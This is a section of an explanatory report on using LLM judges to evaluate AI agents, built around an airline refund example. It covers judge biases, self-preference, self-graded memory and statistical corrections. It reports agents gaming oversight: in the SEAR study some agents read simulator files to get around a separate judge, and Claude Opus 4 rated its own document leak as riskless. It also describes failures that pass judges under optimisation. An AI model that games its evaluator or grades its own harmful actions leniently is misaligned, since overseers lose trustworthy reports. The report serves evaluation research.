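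It is also easier for a judge to confirm that something happened than to notice that something is missing. A screenshot can show that the agent completed a step, but a judge has to notice an absence to see that a subgoal is impossible or that an agent never established that a passenger was entitled to cancel. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught every missing eligibility check, but its instructions listed a short, fixed procedure, and each run had only about six steps. A real airline's policy has many more conditions, which vary from case to case.

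When people disagree about the standard, a judge has no consistent standard to match. This was clearest for policy compliance in Im's study, where calling every episode compliant matched the final human labels 69% of the time and no evaluator did better. A judge can also fail when people agree. In OSWorld-Pro, people agreed well about impossible subgoals, but Sol still missed most of them.

These patterns suggest asking the judge several narrow questions instead of one broad one. For example, an airline could give the judge the payment record and ask whether the refund reached the card the passenger named, rather than ask whether the agent handled the cancellation well. For a live cancellation, nobody may know yet whether the passenger was entitled to a refund, so the judge will still have to interpret the policy on that point. The airline can check these interpretations by comparing the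 judge's verdicts with an expert's on a sample of cases.

### Choosing between checks, people and judges

LLM judges are much cheaper than people. Im paid $5.10 to have GPT-4.1-mini judge all 2,160 episodes twice with the policy, or about a quarter of a cent per episode. Mohammadi's step-checking judge took about 10 seconds per run on one workstation. Long computer tasks cost more to judge because the judge has to read many screenshots. Wang and colleagues spent about $250 judging 305 tasks with Sol at its highest reasoning setting, or 82 cents per task. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost 5 cents per task but was less accurate.

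Their human annotators needed 5 to 20 hours per task to label every step, which would cost $250 to $1,000 at the $50 an hour that Do and colleagues paid. Deciding only whether the agent succeeded would take much less time.

| | Outcome checks | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High to write, almost nothing to run | Minutes to hours of paid work per episode | From under a cent to about a dollar per episode |
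| Speed | Fast, but some outcomes take weeks to appear | Slow | Seconds to minutes |
| Coverage | Only tasks with tests or an answer key | Almost any task, but usually a small sample | Every recorded episode, but only what the record contains |
| Typical error | Failing valid work that differs from the answer key, and missing anything the check doesn't inspect | Missing hidden failures when rushed, and disagreeing about unclear standards | Passing failures that look orderly, or failing correct work when the prompt makes them strict |

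## Which biases distort an LLM judge's ratings?

When a judge passes a failed cancellation, the error may be random or may come from a bias. A bias is an error that recurs whenever some irrelevant feature is present. Suppose a judge scores episodes from 0 to 100, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. These errors shift the average by about 1 point over 100 episodes and by about 0.1 over 10,000. If the judge also adds 5 points to every reply that contains an apology, and the agent always apologises, the average stays 5 points too high however many episodes the airline collects.

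Even random errors in pass-or-fail verdicts can bias the measured success rate. If a judge gets a random 10% of verdicts wrong, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time appears to succeed only 66% of the time, because there are more successes than failures to misjudge. Judging more episodes doesn't correct this. As with human raters, a majority vote over repeated judgements of the same episode helps only if the mistakes are independent, and a biased judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

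### The order of the options

Researchers measure order bias by showing a judge the same two answers tw, with their positions swapped the second time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran this test on 21 models using MT-Bench and calculated how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. It was 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.3 for GPT-5.4, although they had turned off built-in reasoning in GPT-5.4 and several other models. If an airline used Qwen 3 8B to compare two equally good versions of its agent and always put the new one in the favoured position, the new version would win about 69% of the time.

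Order effects that run in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini preferred the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which could easily be chance, but the paper reports significant order effects on 24 of the 29. The direction can also change with the task. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in that study, but on a set of text summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it usually favoured the second when its verdict depended on the order.

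The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts conflict. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which swapping the order raised a judge's consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. Scoring one episode at a time doesn't entirely avoid the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the possible scores in a prompt also affected six judges' ratings. An operator can vary that order too.

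Feng and colleagues tested the effect of answer order on a larger scale with a suite called SAGE. It has 650 questions with six answers each, so a judge compares 15 pairs per question, each in both orders. The answers come from models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set. The table shows how often the two verdicts on a pair conflicted.

| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
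|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |
| People | 15% | 33% |

These figures include random changes as well as order bias. The human row also includes disagreement between people, because Feng and colleagues showed the two orders to different annotators. Many hard pairs are probably close to ties, so reversed verdicts on them may have little effect on a comparison of two agents, but they matter to a developer who trains a model on the verdicts.

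Feng and colleagues suspected that LLM judges changed their criteria from pair to pair. When a judge wrote one rubric per question and applied it to every pair, conflicting verdicts fell by 16%. Deeper reasoning also helped a little. Debate among several copies of a model usually made verdicts less consistent.

### Length, style and cited sources

Early studies found that judges preferred longer answers. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, but they warn that this result covers a single prompt for comparing two answers. Agents' failed episodes tend to run longer, so length can also be real evidence of failure. A fairer test compares long and short episodes with the same verified outcome. If the judge passes a larger share of long failures than short ones, it has a length bias that the airline should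 correct.

The cleanest way to test for bias from tone and formatting is to change a transcript's style while keeping its facts the same. For example, a judge should still rate a failed cancellation as a failure when the transcript is rewritten to sound polite. LLMBar, a benchmark that Feng and colleagues used to check SAGE, includes a related test that pairs each correct answer with a wrong one written to look appealing. Across 13 models, those that were less consistent on SAGE's easy set also made more mistakes on LLMBar (rank correlation 0.80). This suggests that inconsistent judges are more easily misled by appearance, but it doesn't measure the effect of tone or formatting separately.

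*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines authority bias as a judge's tendency to defer to responses that cite sources, but gives no measurement of it. An airline could measure it by adding an irrelevant fare-rule citation to failed responses and checking whether the judge passes more of them. Checking what each cited rule requires would address the problem directly, but only for citations that a person or program can look up.

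Text written by the agent under review can sway an LLM judge. This is one reason *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues for basing grades on records from external systems instead of the agent's own account.

### When the prompt shows the agent's answer

A judge that sees the agent's conclusion may look for reasons to accept it instead of checking the evidence. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) studied it in systems that decide whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. In one example, an entry called "The Fast and the Furious" referred to the 2001 film, and the other entry referred to the whole franchise. The system correctly decided that they didn't match, but the judge rated that decision only 3 out of 10.

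Three models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, rated how well the evidence supported each decision. Their AUROC for separating correct decisions from incorrect ones ranged from 0.12 to 0.87 (0.5 is chance). When the models predicted matches without seeing the system's decision, they reached 0.98 to 1.00 on general databases with one system, and 0.93 to 0.95 on biomedical entries. They did much worse with another system on databases with nearly identical names.

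This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because removing it also changed the task from rating a decision to making one. The low scores are also hard to reconcile with a separate sample of 102 pairs, on which the models' ratings agreed closely with the researchers' (kappa 0.74 to 0.87).

Ravideshik and Kejriwal then reversed the displayed decision and kept the evidence the same. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, scores moved by more than 2 points out of 10 in 53% to 99% of pairs. A good judge's scores could also move this much, because reversing a correct decision makes it wrong, so the direction of the change is more informative. If a judge follows the label, its score should rise when the label changes to "match" and fall when it changes to "non-match". A judge that follows the evidence should fit this pattern in at most about half of cases. With the step-by-step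 prompt, 12 of the 15 combinations of judge, system and database fit it in 50% of cases or fewer. The clearest sign of label-following came from a shorter prompt on databases with nearly identical names, where scores fit the pattern in 70–80% of cases.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest shifts, but it also agreed most closely with the researchers, so its shifts may have been larger because it was better at detecting wrong decisions, not because it was more biased.

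The label here was the system's own decision, not a verified answer. Verified answers can help, as they did when Claude Sonnet 5 judged tasks on a simulated iPhone. To limit anchoring, an airline could hide the agent's closing claim that it issued the refund and ask the judge which card received the money. A program could then compare the judge's answer with the request. The entity-alignment results support trying this but don't show how much it would help. Even when the model wasn't shown the system's decision, it wrongly matched the film with the franchise and gave a confidence of 8 out of 10.

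### Does a judge favour its own model's work?

In *Judging LLM-as-a-judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) reported that LLM judges tended to prefer answers like their own. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models could recognise text they had written, and that models better at this more strongly preferred their own text.

A judge can rate its own model's work higher because that work is better. To separate this from bias, researchers compare ratings of work with the same verified quality. Suppose two agents each fail 100 cancellations, and the judge passes 40 of the failures from the agent that runs on its own model but only 25 from the other. A higher success rate can't explain the gap, because all of these cancellations failed. However, one agent's failures may be harder to spot than the other's.

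In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) made this comparison with 12 models, each as both writer and judge. They divided a judge's false-pass rate on its own work by its average false-pass rate on work from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, where the criteria were software tests, GPT-5's ratio was 20, compared with 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3-235B. On IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were close to 1, and only two were clearly above it.

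GPT-5's ratio can be high even though its verdicts were right 97% of the time. If it wrongly passed 1% of other models' failed tests, a ratio of 20 would mean it wrongly passed 20% of its own. GPT-5 is also a strong programmer, so its remaining mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared work that the 12 judges found similarly hard to assess. In the three harder groups, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15. GPT-oss-120B's ratio in the hardest group fell to 1.1, so difficulty could explain much of its original result.

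Another explanation is that the judge makes the same mistake twice. If a model misunderstands the fare rules when cancelling a booking, it may misunderstand them again when judging the cancellation. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They measured how likely a judge was to choose its own inferior answer over a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge chose that answer just as often, the cause was poor judgement rather than a preference for its own work.

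| Judge and task | Questions | Chance of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 59 | 49% | −18 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 144 | 31% | −5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general instructions | 2,038 | 39% | 7 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 20 | 54% | 20 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice exam | 58 | 65% | 23 points |

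On average, about 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The effect vanished for the summaries, which came from the same news datasets that Panickssery and colleagues had used. Some larger models still favoured their own answers. Most of the judges dated from 2024, and some results are based on few questions.

The newer judges in Pombal and colleagues' study may therefore have a stronger self-preference, or they may be more likely to overlook the errors they made when writing the code. Either cause would make an airline's trust estimate too high. A judge from an unrelated model family can help with both, while hiding which model did the work helps only with self-preference.

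Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference can also benefit other models in the judge's family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges rated agents that handled customer complaints, and each rated its own family most favourably relative to its own average. The four families can't all be the best, so quality can't explain the whole pattern. GPT-5 showed the weakest self-preference of the four, despite its high ratio on code, so an operator has to measure self-preference on the task in question.

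In Pombal and colleagues' tests, self-preference was stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked each answer against a rubric. On medical conversations, it was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 rated its own answers about 4.6 points higher than a panel of other judges did, after adjusting for GPT-5's general strictness. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it, partly because judges can share errors.

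### Agents rating their own actions

An agent often checks its work in the same conversation where it did the work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes its ratings more lenient. They had models rate an action either in a fresh conversation, where the action appeared in the user's message, or in a conversation where it appeared in the model's own earlier turn. The action was the same in both cases, so its quality can't explain any difference in ratings.

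On SWE-bench coding tasks, when a model rated patches for correctness in a fresh conversation, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated a patch from its previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its ratings rose mainly for the incorrect ones. The AUROC of 0.99 is far higher than those on Kaddour and colleagues' harder tasks, so the size of the drop may be different there.

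The effect can be severe in individual cases. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 after leaking the documents itself. Equally large changes in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. Letting models reason more didn't consistently reduce the effect.

Telling a model that it had written the action had little effect. The bias was strongest when the action appeared in the model's own turn and the model had actually produced it. A developer who tests a self-checking agent only on examples from other sources may therefore overestimate how well it will catch its own mistakes. Starting a fresh conversation for the review removes the effect of the shared conversation, but the reviewer can still miss the same mistakes as the agent. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' self-preference test had no record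 of doing the work but were still overconfident.

### Overconfident judges

A judge is overconfident if the confidence it reports is higher than the share of its verdicts that are right. Suppose an airline accepts verdicts with at least 90% confidence and sends the rest to staff. If the judge reports 95% confidence for each of 1,000 verdicts, the airline would expect about 50 to be wrong. If only 74% are right, 260 are wrong, and staff see none of them.

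An operator can measure this with the Brier score and ECE, as for an agent, using verified outcomes. Norman and colleagues couldn't do so for their 21 judges because most providers don't reveal the probabilities that models assign to their words. Roytburg and colleagues had these probabilities for the judges they tested. When a judge had answered a question badly, it was about as certain when voting on another model's inferior answer as when voting on its own. Misplaced certainty therefore doesn't seem to depend on which model wrote the answer, and having the judge rate another model's work instead of its own wouldn't remove it.

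### Why consistency doesn't make a judge right

Agreement between repeated runs of a judge can mislead operators, who sometimes treat it as a measure of confidence. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability that Norman and colleagues measured, 0.992, but also the strongest order bias. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Im's GPT-4.1-mini judge gave the same verdict across runs on 98.2% of episodes but still passed most of the failed ones.

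Inconsistency proves that some verdicts are wrong. If a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking fits all three verdicts. Feng and colleagues count the fewest verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. On SAGE's hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed an average of 4.1 changes among its 30 verdicts per question, so at least 14% were wrong if the answers have any true ranking. For GPT-5-Chat, the minimum was 22%. The actual error rates could be much higher, because a judge that ranked every answer by length would need no changes even if that ranking was wrong.

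Judges, like human raters, can also agree and be wrong. Suppose two judges both pass all 70 of an agent's successful cancellations, and also pass the same 25 of its 30 failures because those transcripts sound polite. The judges agree on every case, so their kappa is 1, but they miss most of the failures.

A judge that agrees well with people on one kind of task may still do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges at matching human preferences on MT-Bench, but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness. An airline that wants to count correct refunds should therefore test its judge on refunds whose outcomes it has verified.

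## What happens when a judge's errors feed back into an agent's memory and trust?

An airline that never tests its judge on verified refunds may trust its agent too much. Suppose the agent gets 60% of cancellations right, and the judge passes 95% of those and 40% of the ones the agent gets wrong. Correct passes make up 57% of all cancellations (0.60 × 0.95) and false passes make up 16% (0.40 × 0.40), so the recorded pass rate is 73%, which is 13 points above the agent's actual success rate. Collecting more ratings from this judge makes the airline more certain of the 73% figure without correcting it.

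Suppose a new version of the agent succeeds only 40% of the time, but its failures look more convincing and the false-pass rate rises to 0.70. The pass rate is then 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 80%, so trust has risen seven points even though performance has fallen twenty. In the earlier example, the airline would let the agent act alone at 80%. With a true success rate of 40%, letting it do so loses the airline an average of $20 per cancellation. If staff then stop reviewing cancellations, the airline also stops collecting the outcomes that would have revealed the drop.

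### Optimising against a flawed judge

The false-pass rate can rise because people and training methods select for high ratings. A failure that looks like a success earns the same rating as a real success, and it may be easier to produce. An airline that compared these two versions by pass rate would choose the worse one, and reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection thousands of times. After the training that Wen and colleagues studied, wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote, although a later paper cast doubt on the size of the effect.

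Retries create a milder version of the problem. Suppose the original agent drafts each cancellation, redrafts it if the judge fails the first draft, and submits the first draft if both fail. If the drafts and verdicts are independent, true success rises from 60% to 73%, so even this judge is useful. But the share of cancellations with a draft that the judge passes rises from 73% to 93%, so the overstatement grows from 13 points to about 20. If the agent can't handle a request at all, retrying only makes a false pass more likely. The chance of at least one is 40% with one draft, 64% with two and 92% with five.

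### Learning from self-judged episodes

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the memory system whose instructions Nakayashiki used in the study of unlucky failures. After each task, an LLM judge reads the request and the transcript and labels the episode a success or a failure, without seeing the right answer. The model then writes notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. The notes record strategies to reuse from successful episodes and mistakes to avoid from failed ones. Before a new task, the system finds the most similar past tasks and adds their notes to the agent's instructions.

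The notes helped even though nobody had verified the labels. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, they raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9%, and of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. The system also beat a memory of raw transcripts and a memory of routines from successful episodes by 3.7 to 6.7 points.

A false pass can still lead the system to save a mistake as advice. If the judge passes the episode in which the passenger got a voucher instead of a card refund, the system may store a note recommending vouchers. The WebArena gains suggest that good notes outweighed bad ones on those tasks, but they don't show how many notes were bad.

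### How mistakes become trusted memories

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents store their own mistakes as successes. The researchers had models answer factual questions, grade their own answers and store both, and compared the grades with the right answers only afterwards. Claude Haiku 4.5 had passed 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers didn't establish the right answers in the same way for all three.

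Inflated scores can make an agent retrieve wrong memories more often. Suppose an agent has 90 right memories and 10 wrong ones, and is about 7.4 times as likely to retrieve a memory scored 1 as one scored 0. If every score is correct, wrong memories make up 1.5% of what it retrieves. If all the wrong memories are also scored 1, they make up 10%, nearly seven times as much.

The score can also affect how much the agent trusts a memory after retrieving it. Many systems retrieve memories only by their similarity to the new task, so the score doesn't change which ones are retrieved. But the agent is more likely to copy a wrong answer if it is labelled as a past success. Asadolahi and colleagues call the whole pattern the Echo Gap, in which the agent overrates some of its mistakes and those mistakes then have the most influence on later work.

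Recalibrating the scores can't fix this, because a correction curve can't tell a right answer from a wrong one with the same score.

### Why stronger judges repaired little

One remedy is to have another model regrade the memories. Asadolahi and colleagues tried this on 300 memories from Claude Haiku 4.5, lowering the scores of memories that the second model rated doubtful and leaving the answers unchanged. They then measured the correlation between the stored scores and correctness, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. It was 0.22 before any repair.

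| Second opinion | Its correlation with correctness | Correlation of its errors with the self-grade's errors | Stored scores' correlation with correctness after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, answering again several times | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Haiku, told to look for faults | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
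| Average of the three GPT judges | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

The strongest judge raised the correlation only to 0.32. A panel did no better, because its members made similar mistakes. The errors of the two strongest judges correlated at 0.69, and when all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

Checking each answer against retrieved evidence worked far better. Haiku had passed 144 of the 300 answers, of which only 15 were right. The evidence check lowered the scores of 123 of them, and all 123 were wrong. That left 21 trusted memories, 15 of them right. Lowering the scores of 123 passed memories at random would have removed about 13 of the 15 right ones. (Passing 129 wrong answers out of at most 285 gives a false-pass rate of at least 45%, so the 31% reported for Haiku can't describe this same set of memories.)

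Asadolahi and colleagues explain the difference through what they call the Error-Independence Assumption. A useful second grader must track the truth, and its errors must not repeat those of the self-grade. Let *m* be the extent to which the second grader repeats the self-grade's errors, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Let *k* be the variance of its remaining errors divided by the variance of the self-grade's errors. If the operator moves each stored score towards the second opinion by the best possible amount, the share of the self-grade's error variance that disappears is

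(1 − *m*)² / ((1 − *m*)² + *k*).

When *k* = 1, a grader with independent errors removes 50% of the variance. A grader that repeats half of each error removes 20%, and one that repeats 90% removes only 1%. If *m* is 1 or more, the correction can't help.

The experiment doesn't prove that independence was the decisive factor, because the evidence check was also much more accurate than the judges. Independence alone isn't enough, since the repair achieved little when Haiku answered again several times, even though its errors were almost unrelated to those of the self-grades. For factual questions, retrieving evidence can also come close to looking up the answer. An airline can do the same by opening the payment record, but there is no equivalent record for whether a new marketing plan will work.

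### How far can the error compound?

An agent that reads wrong memories may make more mistakes, and the judge will pass some of these into memory too. Asadolahi and colleagues model this with two equations. Let *w* be the wrong share of trusted memories and *e* the agent's error rate. Then

*e* = *e*₀ + κ*w*,

where *e*₀ is the error rate when every trusted memory is right, and κ, the coupling, is how much the error rate would rise if every trusted memory were wrong. With a false-pass rate *F* and a true-pass rate *T*, the wrong share of newly trusted memories is

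*w* = *eF* / (*eF* + (1 − *e*)*T*).

In an illustrative case, the base error rate is 0.40, the coupling is 0.38, the false-pass rate is 0.41 and the true-pass rate is 0.90. If memory had no effect on the agent, the share of trusted memories that are wrong would be 0.164 / (0.164 + 0.54), or 23%. With the coupling, that 23% raises the agent's error rate to 49%, which raises the wrong share to 30%. Further rounds bring the share to 33% and then to about 34%, where it settles.

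By then the agent's true success rate has fallen from 60% to 47%. Its pass rate has fallen only from 70% to 64%, so an operator who watches the pass rate sees less than half of the decline. With a false-pass rate of 0.20 instead of 0.41, the wrong share would settle much lower, at 16%.

The loop can settle at a moderate level of error, but if the agent depends on its memory strongly enough, each round adds more errors than the last until nearly everything it trusts is wrong. Both the illustrative values and those the researchers measured on a real agent are well short of that point.

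### A modest gain on database questions

Asadolahi and colleagues tested that agent on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. Before each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past episodes, along with the grades it had given itself. It then planned and wrote a query, graded its own work and stored the episode. It passed 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its right ones.

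The agent failed 32% of the time when its retrieved memories were clean and 61% of the time when all of them were wrong but trusted. Based on these failure rates, the equations predict that 45% of trusted memories would be wrong, compared with 28% without feedback. The observed share was 42%.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks. The agent's overall error rate of 46% and the grader's pass rates are enough to imply a wrong share of 42%. The equations only had to reproduce the error rate, and the researchers had fitted them to errors from the same run. The link between wrong memories and failure could also come from confusing databases, which make both past and present questions harder. An agent could then retrieve wrong memories and fail without the memories causing the failure. The link held within the easy, medium and hard groups of questions, but databases can still differ within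 each group. It would help to know whether an agent without memory also fails more often on the same questions.

The researchers then changed the memories directly, which is a better test. They lowered a memory's score if its query had crashed, timed out, given inconsistent results or returned nothing when the question called for an answer. They also lowered it if the query searched for a name that wasn't in the question, since the agent may have copied the name from an earlier episode. All of these checks can be run without knowing the right answer. The checks missed many wrong memories, but about 90% of the memories they flagged were wrong, compared with 46% of memories overall.

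The agent answered 52.4% of questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory, and 56.9% with the lowered scores. Lowering the scores thus added 2.9 points over self-graded memory, or about 44 correct answers. The gain was 1.9 points with one ordering of the questions and 3.9 with another, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. Self-graded memory did slightly better than no memory even though the grader passed three-quarters of the failures, apparently because some past episodes were useful enough to outweigh the bad ones.

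### A robot's false successes

An agent that writes programs for a robot usually has no ready-made tests to run. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) survey such agents in *When the World Is the Test Suite* and warn that the evidence that a program works can itself be wrong. They cite a test of 13 detectors that judge robots from images, in which the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures. If the robot succeeds on half of its attempts, 23% of the declared successes are wrong. If it succeeds on only 5%, about 85% of them are wrong. A detector that seems acceptable on an even mix of successes and failures can therefore fill an agent's memory with failures recorded as successes when the task is hard.

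*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write robot control programs and save useful code and notes in a library for later tasks. In the simulated tasks, a separate judge graded each finished program on starting positions the agent had never seen and ignored any success the program reported. Some agents still got around this separation, for example by reading object shapes from the simulator's files.

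The libraries often helped. On RoboLab, the hardest set of simulated tasks, Kimi K3's success rate rose from 30.1% without a library to 51.9% with one. But wrong beliefs stored in a library also carry over to later tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% without a library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with one built by another model. Sol could clearly use stored experience, so the contents of its own library may have been the problem. These scores don't show whether false successes were the cause.

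### Wrong rules that outlast their evidence

Deleting a bad note doesn't necessarily remove its influence. Suppose an airline agent stores the rule "offer a voucher when a refund is slow" and follows it in ten cancellations. If someone deletes the rule, the ten transcripts remain, and the agent may infer the same rule from them again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

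One study compared agents that kept different things in memory over ten rounds of practice, using three models and three benchmarks, which covered household tasks, shopping and science experiments. Agents that kept transcripts and outcomes succeeded on an average of 53.5% of new tasks, compared with 49.0% for those that kept only the rules they had inferred and 49.3% for those that kept both. The most successful agents, at 59.9%, kept the transcripts and outcomes, wrote new advice when a task needed it, and discarded the advice afterwards.

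A more direct test changed only whether the agent kept its advice. Keeping it lowered success in all four comparisons. Llama 4 Scout's success rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7% on household tasks and from 46.3% to 34.0% on shopping. Qwen3-Coder-Next's fell from 96.0% to 92.7% on household tasks and from 54.0% to 47.3% on shopping.

These agents stored observed outcomes, so the harm didn't depend on a judge passing failures. An agent can draw a bad rule from a correct record, and false passes would add wrong outcomes to the record as well. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou describe their evidence as associations consistent with error reproduction. The experiments don't establish that reproduced errors caused the losses, since stored rules could also hurt by being too general for the next task. Still, the results favour keeping the original episodes, because an operator can check them again, whereas a rule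 may not show which outcomes it came from.

### When is a noisy judge good enough?

Judge errors did little damage in *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026), which turns failed episodes into training examples. For example, an agent that fails to find a product under a price limit may still have compared seven suppliers correctly. The method writes a new request that the episode does satisfy, and LLM judges decide whether the two match. Ding trained Qwen2.5-7B on the accepted examples and tested it on 200 website tasks it hadn't been trained on.

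| How the method accepted examples | Wrong examples | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges from different model families | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| One model judging twice | 4.4% | 26.0% |
| One judge | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| No minimum confidence | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| Original successes only, no rewritten failures | – | 17.8% |

Using one judge instead of two doubled the share of wrong examples but lowered the success rate by only 0.8 percentage points, fewer than two of the 200 tasks. The single judge also accepted more examples, and the extra data may have made up for some of the wrong ones. Even with 15% wrong examples, the model did better than one trained only on the original successes.

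Ding gives a rough bound that helps explain this. If 94.1% of the accepted examples are right, training on them still helps unless a wrong example does about 16 times as much harm as a right one does good. The judges were also separate from the model in training, and no step in the method favoured the examples they had overrated most. Two further rounds, in which the trained model produced new failures for the judges to sort, raised success to 27.9% and then 28.2%. Judging errors become more dangerous when an agent grades itself, reuses whatever it rated highly, and stores the results under the same grades, because each round can then repeat the mistakes of the previous one.

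The kind of error a judge makes matters as well as the amount. Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, had GPT-5.5 write its own judge from a company's policy and tool descriptions, without giving it any correct answers. They froze the judge so it couldn't drift. The judge read both the transcript and the final state of the database. If the judge marked an attempt as failed, the agent tried again, and the second attempt replaced the first only if it passed or scored clearly higher.

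These judges were very strict, passing at most 10 failed attempts in each simulated setting but rejecting dozens or hundreds of successful ones. After a false fail, the agent usually just tried again, whereas a false pass would have let a wrong result through. In five repeats of 43 or 44 tasks each, the full system succeeded on 89.5% of tasks, compared with 81.7% for the plain agent. Removing the second attempt lowered the success rate by 7.8 percentage points, about the whole gain over the plain agent. However, in separate single runs on airline tasks, the method didn't beat the plain agent with either of the two models tested.

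A judge that is useful for deciding when to retry can still be useless for estimating how much to trust an agent. On the airline tasks, the strict judge passed only 6% of cases, while the agent succeeded on 66%. An operator who added those verdicts to the agent's track record would conclude that it almost always fails, and would probably stop using it.

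## How can verified outcomes correct an unreliable judge?

An airline can still use a biased judge if it verifies the outcomes of some cancellations, for example by checking the payment records. It can then measure how often the judge is wrong and adjust the agent's estimated success rate. This corrects the average over many cancellations but doesn't show which ones went wrong.

### Working back from the error rates

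Epidemiologists face the same problem when a screening test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978. If *s* is the true success rate, *T* the true-pass rate and *F* the false-pass rate, then

pass rate = *sT* + (1 − *s*)*F*.

Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (pass rate − *F*) / (*T* − *F*).

The judge in the previous section's example passed 95% of successes and 40% of failures, and its pass rate was 73%. The correction gives (0.73 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.60, which is the agent's true success rate.

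Dividing by 0.55 also multiplies the sampling error by about 1.8, even if the airline knows both error rates exactly. After 1,000 ratings, the margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points for the pass rate and about 5 points for the corrected rate. The multiplier grows as *T* and *F* get closer. The strict judge that Asgari and colleagues tested on airline tasks passed only 6% of cases, although the agent succeeded on 66%. Its true-pass rate was therefore at most 9%, and the correction would multiply the sampling error by at least 11.

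The airline also has to estimate *T* and *F* from verified cases, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. They simulated a judge that passed 90% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 rated responses and 200 labelled ones. Their 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw pass rate almost never did. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The intervals for six models' win rates were reliable but 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

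In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the judge in that example passes 30% of all responses and 30% of incorrect ones, so the estimated success rate is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. If the judge passed 70% of all responses, their formula would give an interval about 17 points wide from 200 labels.

An airline may only need to know whether its agent meets the 80% threshold for acting alone. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the judge's estimated error rates in a statistical test for this kind of question. The test limits the chance of wrongly concluding that an agent meets the threshold.

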